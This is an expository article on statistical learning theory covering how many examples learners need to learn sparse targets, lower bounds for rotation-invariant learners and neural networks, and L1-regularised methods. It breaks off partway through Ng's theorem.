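# Sample efficiency of learning sparse features in neural networks

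## What sparse features and sample efficiency mean

The sample efficiency of a learning method describes how few training examples it needs to learn something. In many problems, the thing to learn depends on a small part of the available information. A diagnosis may depend on three of the thousand measurements in a patient's record, and a language model may use only a handful of its many internal features to represent that a text is in French. Research on learning such concepts centres on the difference between two kinds of method. Methods with a built-in preference for solutions that use few inputs need a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while methods that treat every direction of the input space alike need a number that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A thousandfold increase in irrelevant inputs therefore adds a fixed amount to the first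 number and multiplies the second by a thousand. Ng (2004) proved an early version of both results in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*.

### Basic terms

In supervised learning, a program (the learner) receives n examples, each with an input x and a label y, and produces a rule that predicts the labels of new inputs. Each input is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d. A loss measures how far a prediction is from the label, often as the squared difference. The excess risk of a learned rule is its expected loss on new examples minus the lowest possible expected loss. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly computes how the average loss on the examples changes with each parameter and moves all parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples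 a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability.

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Logistic regression turns such a sum s into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the example belongs to one of two classes. Each unit in a fully connected layer computes its own weighted sum of all the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result.

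A rotation of the input space replaces every x by Ux, where U is an orthogonal matrix. Lengths and angles stay the same, but each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees sends (x₁, x₂) to ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2), so a label that depended on x₁ alone now depends on both coordinates. A learner is rotation-invariant if its predictions stay the same when we apply the same rotation to all the training and test inputs. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* why this is true of any network with a fully connected first layer, provided that gradient descent trains it from random starting weights with no preferred direction. If the inputs rotate, the first-layer weights rotate with them throughout training, so the weighted sums passed to the rest of the network do not change.

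### Four meanings of "sparse feature"

The word "feature" has two meanings. In statistics it means one of the inputs, a column in the data table. In research on how neural networks work internally, it means a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers that its units output). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature in this second sense: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit. They leaned towards the third without committing to it. The word "sparse" has at least four meanings.

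The kind of sparsity that matters most for sample efficiency is when the target function depends on only k of the d inputs, with k much smaller than d. When inputs and labels are binary, theorists call such a function a k-junta, and *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) traces the problem of learning one to work by Blum and Langley in 1994. This sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the inputs generally destroys it.

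A function may instead vary along only a few directions, so that its value depends on r weighted sums of the inputs, f(x) = g(Lx), where L is a matrix with r rows and g is a function of r numbers. Statisticians call this a multi-index model. The average of all d inputs is an example, with one relevant direction and d relevant inputs. *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) calls functions of this type "sparse", which can be confusing because learning them takes a quite different number of examples from learning functions of few inputs. According to *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025), locating r unknown directions to within an error ε takes order dr/ε² examples, since specifying an r-dimensional subspace takes about dr numbers. That figure is linear in d however small r is. If there is a single direction and only k of its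 entries are nonzero, order k log(2d/k) examples are enough, as long as the average slope of g is not zero. Relevant directions become important when the target is nonlinear, because a network then has to find the directions as well as fit g.

In interpretability research, sparsity usually describes how often a feature occurs and doesn't involve a label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) defines sparsity as the probability that a feature is zero, while *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) assigns each feature its own firing probability. A feature for legal Latin would be sparse in this sense, since most text contains none. Elhage and colleagues showed in small networks that a layer can store more rare features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In one of their models, five features that were each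 absent 90% of the time fitted into two dimensions.

Rare concepts take more random samples to learn because few of those samples are positive examples. If one text in a thousand contains a concept, finding ten positive examples takes on average 10,000 random texts. Superposition also matters, because a network may represent a single feature across many of its units. A concept that depends on one such feature can be a sparse target for a learner that uses recovered features but a dense target for one that uses raw activations. Both issues arise when researchers train classifiers on the activations of language models.

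Sparsity can also describe the weights of a network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with as few as about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The parts of these networks that carried out simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with a comparable loss. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports interpretable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a high impact on the loss, compared with 0–3% in dense networks. In a linear model, having few nonzero weights is the same as depending on few inputs. This doesn't hold in deeper networks, since one with few weights per unit can still use every input, and a dense one can compute a function of a single input. Weight sparsity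 is therefore more relevant to how easily people can interpret a trained network than to how many examples it needed.

### One relevant input among 1,024

In a simple example, the label is an exact copy of one of d = 1,024 inputs, each of which is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner knows all of this except which input the label copies. It can start with all 1,024 inputs as candidates and eliminate any that disagrees with the label on any example. The right input is never eliminated. A wrong one matches the label by chance half the time, so it survives n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. On average, about one wrong candidate remains after 10 examples and about 0.001 after 20. Doubling the number of inputs requires one more example to keep this average about the same, so a million inputs require about 30 examples to reach 0.001.

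A learner that fits a general linear model does not assume that a single input determines the output. Each example gives one equation, w·x = y, in 1,024 unknown weights. Determining them takes 1,024 linearly independent examples, after which linear regression recovers the relevant input exactly. After 20 examples, the solutions still fill a space of 1,004 dimensions. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on the squared loss converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. By symmetry, that solution gives the relevant input an average weight of 20/1,024, or about 0.02, instead of the correct value of 1, and gives small weights to the other inputs.

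Label noise changes the number of examples needed, but that number still grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the learner can't rule out an input after one mismatch, because the relevant input sometimes disagrees with the label too. It can instead rank the inputs by how often they match the labels, which is around 90% of the time for the relevant input and 50% for the others. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that after n examples, any given input has a probability of at most e^(−0.08n) of falling on the wrong side of 70%. With 173 examples, the 70% threshold separates the relevant input from all 1,023 others with probability at least 0.999.

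Noise has a worse consequence for learners that treat all directions alike. Warmuth and colleagues proved that these learners remain inferior on sparse linear targets even when the number of examples n exceeds the number of inputs d. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for logistic regression in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*. In that setting the noise comes from using hard labels, which are classes sampled from the true probabilities, rather than soft labels, which are the probabilities themselves. Results in this area therefore depend on the noise variance σ² and the ratio m = n/d.

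### Counting the candidates

Elimination also works with k relevant inputs, but the candidates are then subsets of k inputs instead of single inputs. The number of ways to choose k inputs out of d is C(d,k). Its logarithm lies between k log(d/k) and k log(ed/k), with e ≈ 2.718, so it is of order k log(d/k) when k is much smaller than d. For example, the label might be the product of three hidden ±1 inputs, which is called a sparse parity. There are 178,433,024 possible triples among 1,024 inputs. Each wrong triple matches the label on half of all examples, so after 38 examples about 0.0006 wrong triples remain on average. There are about 174,000 times as many candidates as with one relevant input, but elimination needs not quite twice as many examples.

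A general bound lies behind these counts. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, consider a learner that outputs any rule in agreement with all its training examples, and prove that it succeeds if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where H is the hypothesis class, meaning the set of rules that the learner considers, |H| is the number of rules in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The accuracy parameter ε is the highest acceptable error rate on new inputs. The confidence parameter δ is the highest acceptable probability that an unlucky training set leads to a rule with a larger error. The bound assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution that also produces the new inputs, and that H contains a rule that makes no errors.

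The proof bounds the probability that some rule with an error rate above ε agrees with all n random examples. Each such rule agrees with one example with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all n with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with all n examples is at most |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for n gives the bound. For one relevant input among 1,024, ln|H| is 6.93, and for δ = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is 6.91. Every wrong rule errs half the time, so ε can be just below one half, and the bound comes to 28 examples. The direct count gave 20, and the difference comes from replacing (1 − ε)ⁿ with the larger e^(−εn).

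The same formula shows how much a restriction to sparse rules can reduce the number of examples that suffice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a class with real-valued parameters becomes finite if a computer stores each parameter in 64 bits. A linear model with d such weights then has 2^(64d) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 44.4d, or roughly 45,000 when d is 1,024. If only three weights may be nonzero, ln|H| falls to about 152, of which 19 comes from the choice of which three and 133 from their values. Because the formula gives only a sufficient number of examples, this comparison does not prove that the dense model needs more. That would take a separate argument that a learner fails with fewer.

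Part of the required sample size does not depend on d. A learner that does not know in advance how the label depends on the k relevant inputs may have to learn a table with an entry for each of their 2ᵏ settings. *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent* (Beretta, Harms and Koch, 2025) gives the sample sizes for binary inputs and noise-free labels, up to constant factors. Learning the whole function takes order (2ᵏ + log C(d,k))/ε examples, a result from earlier work. The paper's own theorem covers the easier task of finding k inputs that suffice, which takes order (√(2ᵏ log C(d,k)) + log C(d,k))/ε. The best method is again elimination, which rejects a subset as soon as two examples match on every input in it but have different labels. With 10 relevant inputs among 1,024, log C(d,k) is about 54 and 2ᵏ is 1,024, so learning an arbitrary table takes far more examples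 than the search for its inputs.

### Information, computation and training steps

These counts measure the information in the examples, not the computation needed to use it. About 90 noise-free examples are enough to identify the right subset for a ten-input parity. But there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten inputs out of 1,024, and a computer that checked a billion subsets per second would need more than ten million years to check them all. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes such computational-statistical gaps as common in high-dimensional problems. In these gaps, the data suffice in principle, but no known fast algorithm reaches the optimal rate.

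Extra examples can sometimes reduce the computation needed for learning. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, learns noise-free parities quickly, although it uses about d examples when order k log d would be enough to determine the answer. Gaussian elimination fails when there is noise, and *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) cites a widely held conjecture that the computation required then grows as d raised to a power proportional to k. A learner that needs far more than k log d examples may therefore not favor sparse solutions, or it may favor them but have no computationally feasible way to find them. The second explanation is weak for linear targets, because Ng's sparse method only requires solving a convex optimization problem, which computers can do efficiently.

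The number of examples, n, also differs from the number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples. A run of T steps with B fresh examples per step uses n = TB examples, while a run that reuses a fixed set can continue for any number of steps without increasing n. With 1,000 examples in batches of 100, one pass takes 10 steps and 50 passes take 500, but n is 1,000 in both cases. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a network can learn a k-input parity in order log d steps. Any method that relies on noisy averages over the data needs at least order dᵏ such averages, but a single step can compute many of them, each over a very large batch.

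## Theory: lower bounds for learners that treat all directions alike

With one relevant input among 1,024, elimination needs about 20 noise-free examples and least squares needs 1,024. A deeper network or better tuning might do much better than least squares. A lower bound, which is a proof that every learner of a certain type makes at least a certain average error after n examples, can settle the question. For sparse targets the important type is the rotation-invariant learner. Theorists have proved lower bounds for it since 2004, first for small training sets, then for large noisy ones, and most recently for classification.

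### The formal definition

Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X with n rows and d columns, the labels as a list y, and the learner's prediction for a new input x as ŷ(x; X, y). Rotating the inputs by an orthogonal matrix U turns X into XUᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Rotation invariance then means that

ŷ(Ux; XUᵀ, y) = ŷ(x; X, y)

for every training set, every new input and every U. If the learner uses random numbers, for instance to choose its starting weights, the two sides only need to have the same probability distribution.

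Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is rotation-invariant. For any rotation U, the score w·x equals (Uw)·(Ux), and w and Uw have the same sum of squares. So if w minimises the penalised loss on the original data, Uw minimises it on the rotated data, and the predictions agree. This argument fails for an L1 penalty, because rotation can change the sum of the absolute weights. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which raises that sum from 1 to 1.41. Ng's list of rotation-invariant learners also includes the perceptron, support vector machines with most kernels, and any method that first re-expresses the data in its main directions of variation (principal component analysis). Decision trees that split on one input at a time and naive Bayes, which models each input separately, are not rotation-invariant.

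### Why fully connected networks qualify

*A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) gives a full proof for neural networks, by induction over the training steps. Let the columns of W be the weight vectors of the h first-layer units, and let Z be all the parameters in later layers. Because the first layer is fully connected, the later layers receive only the h weighted sums xᵀW of the input x, so the network's output is some function N(xᵀW, Z).

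Now compare two training runs. The first starts from weights W₀ and uses the original data. The second starts from UW₀ and uses the rotated data. Both start from the same Z₀ and take the examples in the same order. The claim is that after every step t, the second run has first-layer weights UW_t and later-layer parameters Z_t, where W_t and Z_t are the values in the first run. This holds at t = 0 by construction. If it holds after step t − 1, it also holds after step t:

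1. The weighted sums in the second run are (Ux)ᵀ(UW_{t−1}) = xᵀUᵀUW_{t−1}. Since UᵀU is the identity matrix, this equals xᵀW_{t−1}, the sums in the first run.
2. The later layers have the same parameters and receive the same sums in both runs, so they produce the same outputs and losses and make the same update to Z.
3. The gradient for the first layer on one example is xδᵀ, where δ lists how fast the loss changes with each of the h sums. The two runs share the same δ, but the second has Ux in place of x, so its gradient is U(xδᵀ).
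4. Gradient descent with step size η moves the second run's weights from UW_{t−1} to UW_{t−1} − ηU(xδᵀ) = U(W_{t−1} − ηxδᵀ), which is UW_t. Averaging over a batch of examples changes nothing here.

The second run therefore makes the same prediction for Ux as the first run makes for x. In practice nobody rotates the starting weights along with the data, so W₀ and UW₀ must also have the same distribution. Independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and equal variance satisfy this condition, because their joint density depends only on the sum of their squares. Starting all first-layer weights at zero also satisfies it.

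The later layers can have any depth and any differentiable form, because the proof requires only that they receive the input through the first-layer sums. The proof also holds with momentum and an L2 penalty, since these only add multiples of earlier gradients and current weights, which rotate in the same way. Step 4 fails for Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the update for each weight separately, and the proof does not cover convolutional first layers.

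The condition on the starting weights is necessary, because if every first-layer unit starts with the weights (1, 0, …, 0), the network computes the relevant input before any training. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid also show that a weaker symmetry is not enough. Suppose a unit starts at (s, 0, …, 0), where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This distribution is symmetric under reflection through the origin but not under rotation, and the later layers can learn from a single example whether to flip the sign.

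### From invariance to a lower bound

Invariance alone does not limit accuracy. Warmuth and colleagues' 2024 paper on noise gives a general argument for deriving a lower bound from it. The argument assumes that the input distribution is also rotationally symmetric, as it is for independent standard Gaussian inputs. In the sparse problem, the label is y = x₁ plus noise. For each U, there is a rotated problem with the same input distribution but with the label y = (Ux)₁ plus noise. This label usually depends on all d inputs, weighted by the first row of U.

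A rotation-invariant learner has the same expected loss on all these problems. Let x′ = Ux in the rotated problem. Because the input distribution is symmetric, x′ has the same distribution as x, and the label depends on x′ exactly as it depends on x in the sparse problem. The learner trains on x instead of x′, but its predictions are the same either way because it is rotation-invariant.

Next, suppose that someone picks U uniformly at random and keeps it secret. The learner's expected loss does not change, since it was equal for every U. But the learner now faces a problem in which the relevant direction is equally likely to be any direction at all. The best possible learner for that problem is the Bayes-optimal one, which weighs every direction by its probability given the data and then makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss. No learner can beat it, so

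loss of an invariant learner on the sparse problem = its loss on the randomly rotated problem ≥ the Bayes-optimal loss on the randomly rotated problem.

The Bayes-optimal learner can use the exact noise variance, the exact length of the weight vector and unlimited computation. It lacks only the vector's direction. Early stopping, extra width and careful tuning therefore can't take a rotation-invariant network below the bound. Sparse targets are as hard for such a network as dense ones of the same length, although a learner that exploited sparsity could do without most of the examples.

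The inequality holds for any loss and any labeling rule, including nonlinear rules such as the XOR of two inputs. Getting a numerical bound from it requires calculating the Bayes-optimal loss separately for each problem.

### Fewer examples than inputs

Ng had used rotation in a simpler way. In his theorem, the label is 1 if x₁ reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. For every rotation-invariant learner, there is an input distribution on which the learner needs at least order d/ε examples to reach error rate ε with high probability. The proof starts from an older result about linear classifiers, which predict 1 whenever w·x reaches a threshold. In d dimensions, these classifiers have VC dimension d + 1, meaning that the largest set of points they can label in every possible way has d + 1 points. The older result states that for any learner, some linear classifier and some input distribution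 require at least order d/ε examples. Ng rotated that hard problem until its weight vector lay along the first axis. Only one input is then relevant, but an invariant learner makes as many errors as before.

This is a worst-case result, since the hard distribution can be different for each learner and might look nothing like real data. It also seems to conflict with how well support vector machines have performed in very high dimensions. Ng answered that these classifiers do well when the gap between the classes is wide relative to the diameter of the data. Irrelevant inputs increase the diameter without widening the gap. If the label equals one of 1,024 inputs with values ±1, every point lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary, while two points can be 64 apart, or 128 apart with 4,096 inputs.

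Warmuth and colleagues (2020) replaced the learner-dependent distribution with a single problem that is hard for every rotation-invariant learner. The problem uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to each other. The first column contains only +1s. Each of the d rows is multiplied by a random sign to make one input, and the label is that sign, which is also the input's first entry. The weight vector (1, 0, …, 0) therefore predicts every label correctly.

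For any pattern of signs, some rotation moves the d inputs onto the d coordinate axes, so that the first input becomes (√d, 0, …, 0), the second (0, √d, 0, …, 0), and so on. An invariant learner makes the same predictions as if it had trained on these axis vectors. But the axis vectors are the same for every pattern of signs, so they contain no information about the labels. The n labels in the training set contain no information about the others, because the signs are independent. Each unseen label is therefore a coin flip to the learner. The best prediction is 0, with a squared loss of 1, and even if the learner fits all n training examples perfectly, its average loss over the d examples is at least

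1 − n/d.

With d = 1,024, the average loss is at least 0.98 after 20 examples and at least 0.5 after 512. Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 1. These figures are for a learner that never sees the same example twice. If the examples are drawn at random with replacement from the d rows and their negatives, the corresponding loss is (1 − 1/d)ⁿ, which is still 0.37 after 1,024 draws.

A second version of the problem uses any fixed column other than the first as the target and shuffles the rows. The bound is then 1 − n/(d − 1). Derezinski and Warmuth conjectured in 2014 that no neural network trained by gradient descent could learn this problem efficiently. The 2020 proof confirms the conjecture for networks with a fully connected input layer and a rotationally symmetric initialization.

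Orthogonal inputs are unusual, but Gaussian inputs give nearly the same result. After n noise-free examples, the labels determine only the part of the weight vector that lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. If the direction is random, that part accounts on average for a fraction n/d of the squared length, and the rest is equally likely to point either way. The expected squared loss on a new example is therefore at least 1 − n/d. The 2020 paper states the bound as (1 − n/d)² because it averages over d examples, n of which the learner has already seen and may fit perfectly. Least squares attains this bound, so no other rotation-invariant learner does better. A learner that isn't rotation-invariant can solve the same problem with one example by finding the input value that equals the label, since all the values in a Gaussian example are different.

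### Why a fixed feature map does not help

Transforming the inputs first might get around the lower bound. A feature map φ turns each input into a new list of numbers, such as the products of all pairs of its entries, and a linear learner then trains on that list. Kernel methods, including most support vector machines, work this way. A feature map can help with a single known target. In the Hadamard problem, a map that sends every row to the same vector makes the target learnable from one example, but choosing that map requires knowing the target.

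Warmuth and Vishwanathan proved in 2005 that no fixed map of the inputs helps on average over all d possible targets. The argument, as Warmuth and colleagues present it, is about a linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights. Whatever the labels, the final weight vector is a linear combination of the n transformed training inputs. Running the learner once with each of the d columns of the Hadamard matrix H as the target gives d predictions per target, which form one column of a prediction matrix. All its columns are linear combinations of the same n vectors, so the matrix has rank at most n. It would have to be close to H for the learner to be accurate on every target.

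The singular values of a matrix measure how much of it lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and a matrix of rank n can match at most n of them. H has d singular values, each with square d, so any matrix of rank n misses H by a total squared error of at least (d − n)d. Dividing by the d² entries again gives an average loss of at least 1 − n/d. This calculation doesn't depend on any property of φ, so the bound holds even if the transformed inputs have infinitely many entries.

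This second argument does not rely on rotation invariance, and it also covers random ±1 targets, for which the bound becomes 1 − cn/d for some constant c. However, it works only when the rank is limited. For two fully connected linear layers, the rank can reach 2n + 1, which gives a bound of 1 − (2n + 1)/d. For three layers, the rank grows too quickly for the method to work. Nonlinear networks are conjectured to obey a similar bound, on average over targets, after an arbitrary feature map, but this has not been proved.

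### More examples than inputs

All of these bounds fall to zero when n reaches d, because d linearly independent examples let gradient descent reach any weight vector, including the sparse one (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2025, *How rotation invariant algorithms are fooled by noise on sparse targets*, the published version of the 2024 paper). The early bounds are therefore of little use for the many practical datasets that have more examples than input dimensions, but the bound for noisy labels covers that case.

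In this problem, the n = md training inputs consist of m copies of d orthogonal vectors, each of length √d and jointly rotated at random. The label is x₁ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Because of the way the inputs are scaled, the excess risk of a linear predictor ŵ is simply its squared distance from the true weight vector (1, 0, …, 0). Warmuth and colleagues proved that the expected excess risk of every rotation-invariant learner is at least

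((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

By the symmetrisation argument, it is enough to find the Bayes-optimal loss when the true weight vector w is a random point on the sphere of radius 1. That has no simple formula. If the entries of w were independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, however, the Bayes-optimal learner would be ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty. For these inputs its solution is

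ŵ = (md·w + Xᵀξ)/(md + σ²d),

where ξ is the list of noise values. The error has two sources. The penalty shrinks w by a factor of m/(m + σ²), which contributes σ⁴/(m + σ²)² to the expected squared distance. The noise contributes mσ²/(m + σ²)². Together they make σ²/(σ² + m). Earlier results by Marchand and by Dicker show that on the sphere, ridge regression is worse than the Bayes-optimal learner by at most a fraction 1/d of this amount. Subtracting that fraction leaves the factor (d − 1)/d in the theorem.

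For d = 1,024, σ = 1 and m = 128, the training set has 131,072 examples and the bound is (1,023/1,024) · (1/129), or about 0.0077. This is small compared with the excess risk of 1 from always predicting zero, but it is about 1,000 times the excess risk of a least-squares fit that uses only the relevant input.

| Examples (n) | m | Lower bound for rotation-invariant learners | Least squares on all 1,024 inputs | Least squares on the relevant input alone |
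|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.00098 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.00012 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0000076 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 0.00097 | 0.00098 | 0.00000095 |

The last two columns follow from the variance of least squares, which is σ²/n for each estimated weight. With 1,024 weights these variances add up to dσ²/n = σ²/m, and with a single weight the total is just σ²/n. A rotation-invariant learner can reduce the total error by shrinking all the weights together, which halves it when m = 1 but reduces it by less than 1% when m = 128. It cannot shrink the 1,023 irrelevant weights more than the relevant one. Learners biased towards sparse solutions can, and their error comes within a factor of order log d of the last column.

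The bound also gives the minimum number of examples needed for a given accuracy. With σ = 1 and d = 1,024, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes at least 101,000 examples, and doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles that figure. In Warmuth and colleagues' simulations with 1,024 inputs, gradient descent and ridge regression both reached the bound but did not go below it.

Repeated copies of an orthogonal set simplify the mathematics, but the same paper also proves a lower bound for independent examples from any rotationally symmetric distribution in which each input has variance 1. When d is at least 12, this bound is (σ²/(e(σ² + m/2)))^(d/(d−1)), or about 0.0056 for the same d, σ and m as before. The constant is slightly weaker, but the dependence on d/n is the same.

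### Hard and soft labels

Ghosh and colleagues showed that ordinary classification creates the noise by itself, whereas in regression one might hope to avoid the problem by collecting cleaner labels. Their inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the true weight vector w* has unit length and k nonzero entries. The soft label is the probability of class 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x·w*)).

A soft label of 0.731 implies that x·w* = 1, which gives the learner an exact linear equation in the unknown weights. A hard label for the same input is class 1 about 73% of the time and class 0 otherwise, so it gives only noisy information about x·w*. When x·w* = 0, the hard label is equally likely to be either class.

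On n examples, the gradient of the logistic loss is the average of (p̂ − target)·x, where p̂ is the model's predicted probability. If the targets are soft labels, every term is zero at w*. With d linearly independent inputs, the loss is also strictly convex, so w* is its only minimum and training recovers it exactly. If the targets are sampled classes, each term at w* has mean zero over repeated sampling, but its variance is proportional to p(1 − p). The terms generally do not cancel in a finite dataset, so the training loss generally has its minimum somewhere other than w*.

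Ghosh and colleagues proved that with hard labels, any rotation-invariant learner has an expected excess risk of at least c(d − 1)/n once n exceeds a constant multiple of d, where c is a positive constant independent of d and n. The proof starts with the same symmetrisation argument as for regression. The second half is harder because ridge regression no longer gives the Bayes-optimal loss. They instead study the posterior distribution over weight vectors on the sphere, given the data. Near w*, the sphere is approximately a flat space with d − 1 dimensions. The curvature of the training loss limits how precisely n examples can locate w* in that space, and the posterior keeps a variance of order 1/n in each dimension. Excess risk grows with squared distance from w*, so the d − 1 dimensions together contribute order (d − 1)/n.

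Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit logistic regression without a penalty, already has an excess risk of order d/n in this setting. Early stopping or an L2 penalty can therefore improve the constant but not the rate. The best possible rate for targets with k relevant inputs is of order k log(ed/k)/n. With k = 5 and d = 1,024, this reduces the factor multiplying 1/n from 1,023 to about 32, ignoring constants.

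Soft labels help less when examples are scarce. Since each soft label gives x·w* exactly, the problem becomes noise-free linear regression on Gaussian inputs, and the earlier bound of 1 − n/d on the squared error of the predicted score applies when n < d. A rotation-invariant learner therefore still needs about d soft labels, though they remove the slow decline in error after that point. Soft labels are available in distillation, where one model trains on the output probabilities of another, but most classification datasets contain only hard labels.

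### How much depends on symmetric inputs

The proofs for noisy labels require a rotationally symmetric input distribution, which real data rarely have. Neighbouring pixels in an image are correlated, and the columns of a table have distributions with different variances and shapes. Warmuth and colleagues show with two counterexamples that the assumption is necessary.

In the first, the training inputs X are fixed in advance and span all d dimensions, so some combination v of the training examples satisfies vX = (1, 0, …, 0). A learner that stores v can multiply it by the training matrix it receives and use the result as its weights. Rotating the data rotates the weights in the same way, so the learner is rotation-invariant, yet it finds the relevant input without using any labels. This learner has no practical use because it works only for one dataset with the examples in one order, but it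 proves that no lower bound of this kind can hold for a fixed set of inputs.

The second counterexample is more realistic. Suppose the relevant input is twice as large as in the symmetric setup and the other inputs are unchanged. Its variance is then 4, while the others have variance 1, so it becomes the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. A learner that computes this direction and uses it as its weight vector achieves the lowest possible loss. This learner is also rotation-invariant, because principal components rotate with the data. It fails if the direction of greatest variance is unrelated to the label.

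Invariant learners can therefore exploit sparsity when the relevant inputs differ from the others in a way that survives rotation, such as having a larger variance. In principle, a learner that has the covariance matrix of the unrotated data can even undo the rotation, provided the matrix is sufficiently asymmetric. It works out the rotation by comparing that matrix with the covariance of the rotated data, reverses it, and can then use any sparse method. Warmuth and colleagues point out that such a learner would be built specifically for this purpose, and that the practical question is whether standard networks trained by gradient descent do anything similar. The theorems don't answer that question, so it has to be tested experimentally.

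Rescaling every input to the same variance, a routine preprocessing step, is not rotation-invariant because it acts on the original coordinates. It would also remove the advantage in the second counterexample, because the relevant input would no longer have the largest variance.

For inputs with unequal variances, there is some experimental evidence but no general lower bound. Ghosh and colleagues repeated their logistic regression experiments with Gaussian inputs, giving the j-th input a variance proportional to j^(−α). With α = 0, all variances are equal, and the excess risk of the rotation-invariant method grew roughly in proportion to d, as the theorem predicts. With α above 0, it grew more slowly than d, though a gap to the sparse method remained. Their explanation is that errors in the weights of low-variance inputs have little effect on the predictions, so adding more such inputs increases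 the risk less. They also note that the risk depends on whether the relevant inputs have high or low variance, and they list a proof for unequal variances as an open problem.

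## Theory: learners biased towards sparse solutions

The lower bounds do not apply to a learner that treats the original input coordinates differently from mixtures of them. An L1 penalty does this by changing the loss. Multiplicative updates and spindly networks instead change how fast each weight moves during training. On sparse linear targets, these methods can reduce the factor d in the excess risk to roughly k log d.

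### Why an L1 penalty costs only log d

In the noisy regression problem with orthogonal inputs, the least-squares estimate for input i is the true weight plus Gaussian noise ζᵢ of variance σ²/n. The excess risk is the sum of the squares of these d noise terms, which is about dσ²/n.

A learner could avoid most of this error by setting small estimates to zero, if it knew how large the noise terms can get. A single noise term exceeds γ in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−nγ²/(2σ²)), so the probability that any of the d terms does so is at most d times that. Setting this equal to δ and solving for γ gives

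γ = σ√(2 ln(2d/δ)/n).

The number of inputs appears only inside the logarithm because Gaussian tails fall quickly. For d = 1,024, σ = 1, n = 131,072 and δ = 0.001, γ is about 0.015. Doubling d raises γ by about 2% but doubles the sum of the squared noise terms.

An L1 penalty turns this threshold into a learning method, which statisticians call the Lasso. For each weight it minimises ½(w − w^LS)² + λ|w|, where w^LS is the least-squares estimate. The solution moves the estimate towards zero by λ, or sets it to exactly zero if it is smaller than λ in absolute value. With λ = γ, all the irrelevant weights are zero with probability at least 1 − δ, and each relevant weight is off by at most 2γ. The excess risk is then at most

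4kγ² = 8kσ² ln(2d/δ)/n.

With one relevant input and the same numbers as before, this is 0.00089, whereas any rotation-invariant learner has an expected excess risk of at least 0.0077.

The same logarithm follows from the geometry of the constraint, even when the inputs are not orthogonal. The weight vectors with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ B form a region with 2d corners, one at +B and one at −B on each axis. In two dimensions the region is a diamond, while an L2 constraint gives a disc. The loss within the region is often lowest at a corner or along an edge, where some weights are exactly zero.

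How badly a learner can overfit depends on how closely the allowed weight vectors can match pure noise. The match w·ζ is linear in w, so its maximum over the L1 region is at a corner and equals B times the largest |ζᵢ|. Over an L2 ball of radius B, the maximum is in the direction of the noise vector ζ and equals B times the length of ζ, which depends on all d noise terms. With d = n = 1,024 and σ = 1, the average maximum is at most 0.12B for the L1 region and about B for the L2 ball.

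### Ng's theorem and experiments

Ng proved a logarithmic upper bound for logistic regression with an L1 constraint. The bound holds for any distribution of inputs with values between −1 and 1. The learner sets aside a fixed fraction of the n examples for validation. It fits the model to the rest with the L1 norm of the weights limited to at most B, for B = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to a maximum C, and keeps the fit with the lowest validation loss.

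Suppose that some weight vector w* has only k nonzero entries, each at most K in absolute value, and that C ≥ kK. To make the expected loss of the chosen model at most ε above that of w*, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for n to be of order

log d · poly(k, K, C, 1/ε, log(1/δ)),

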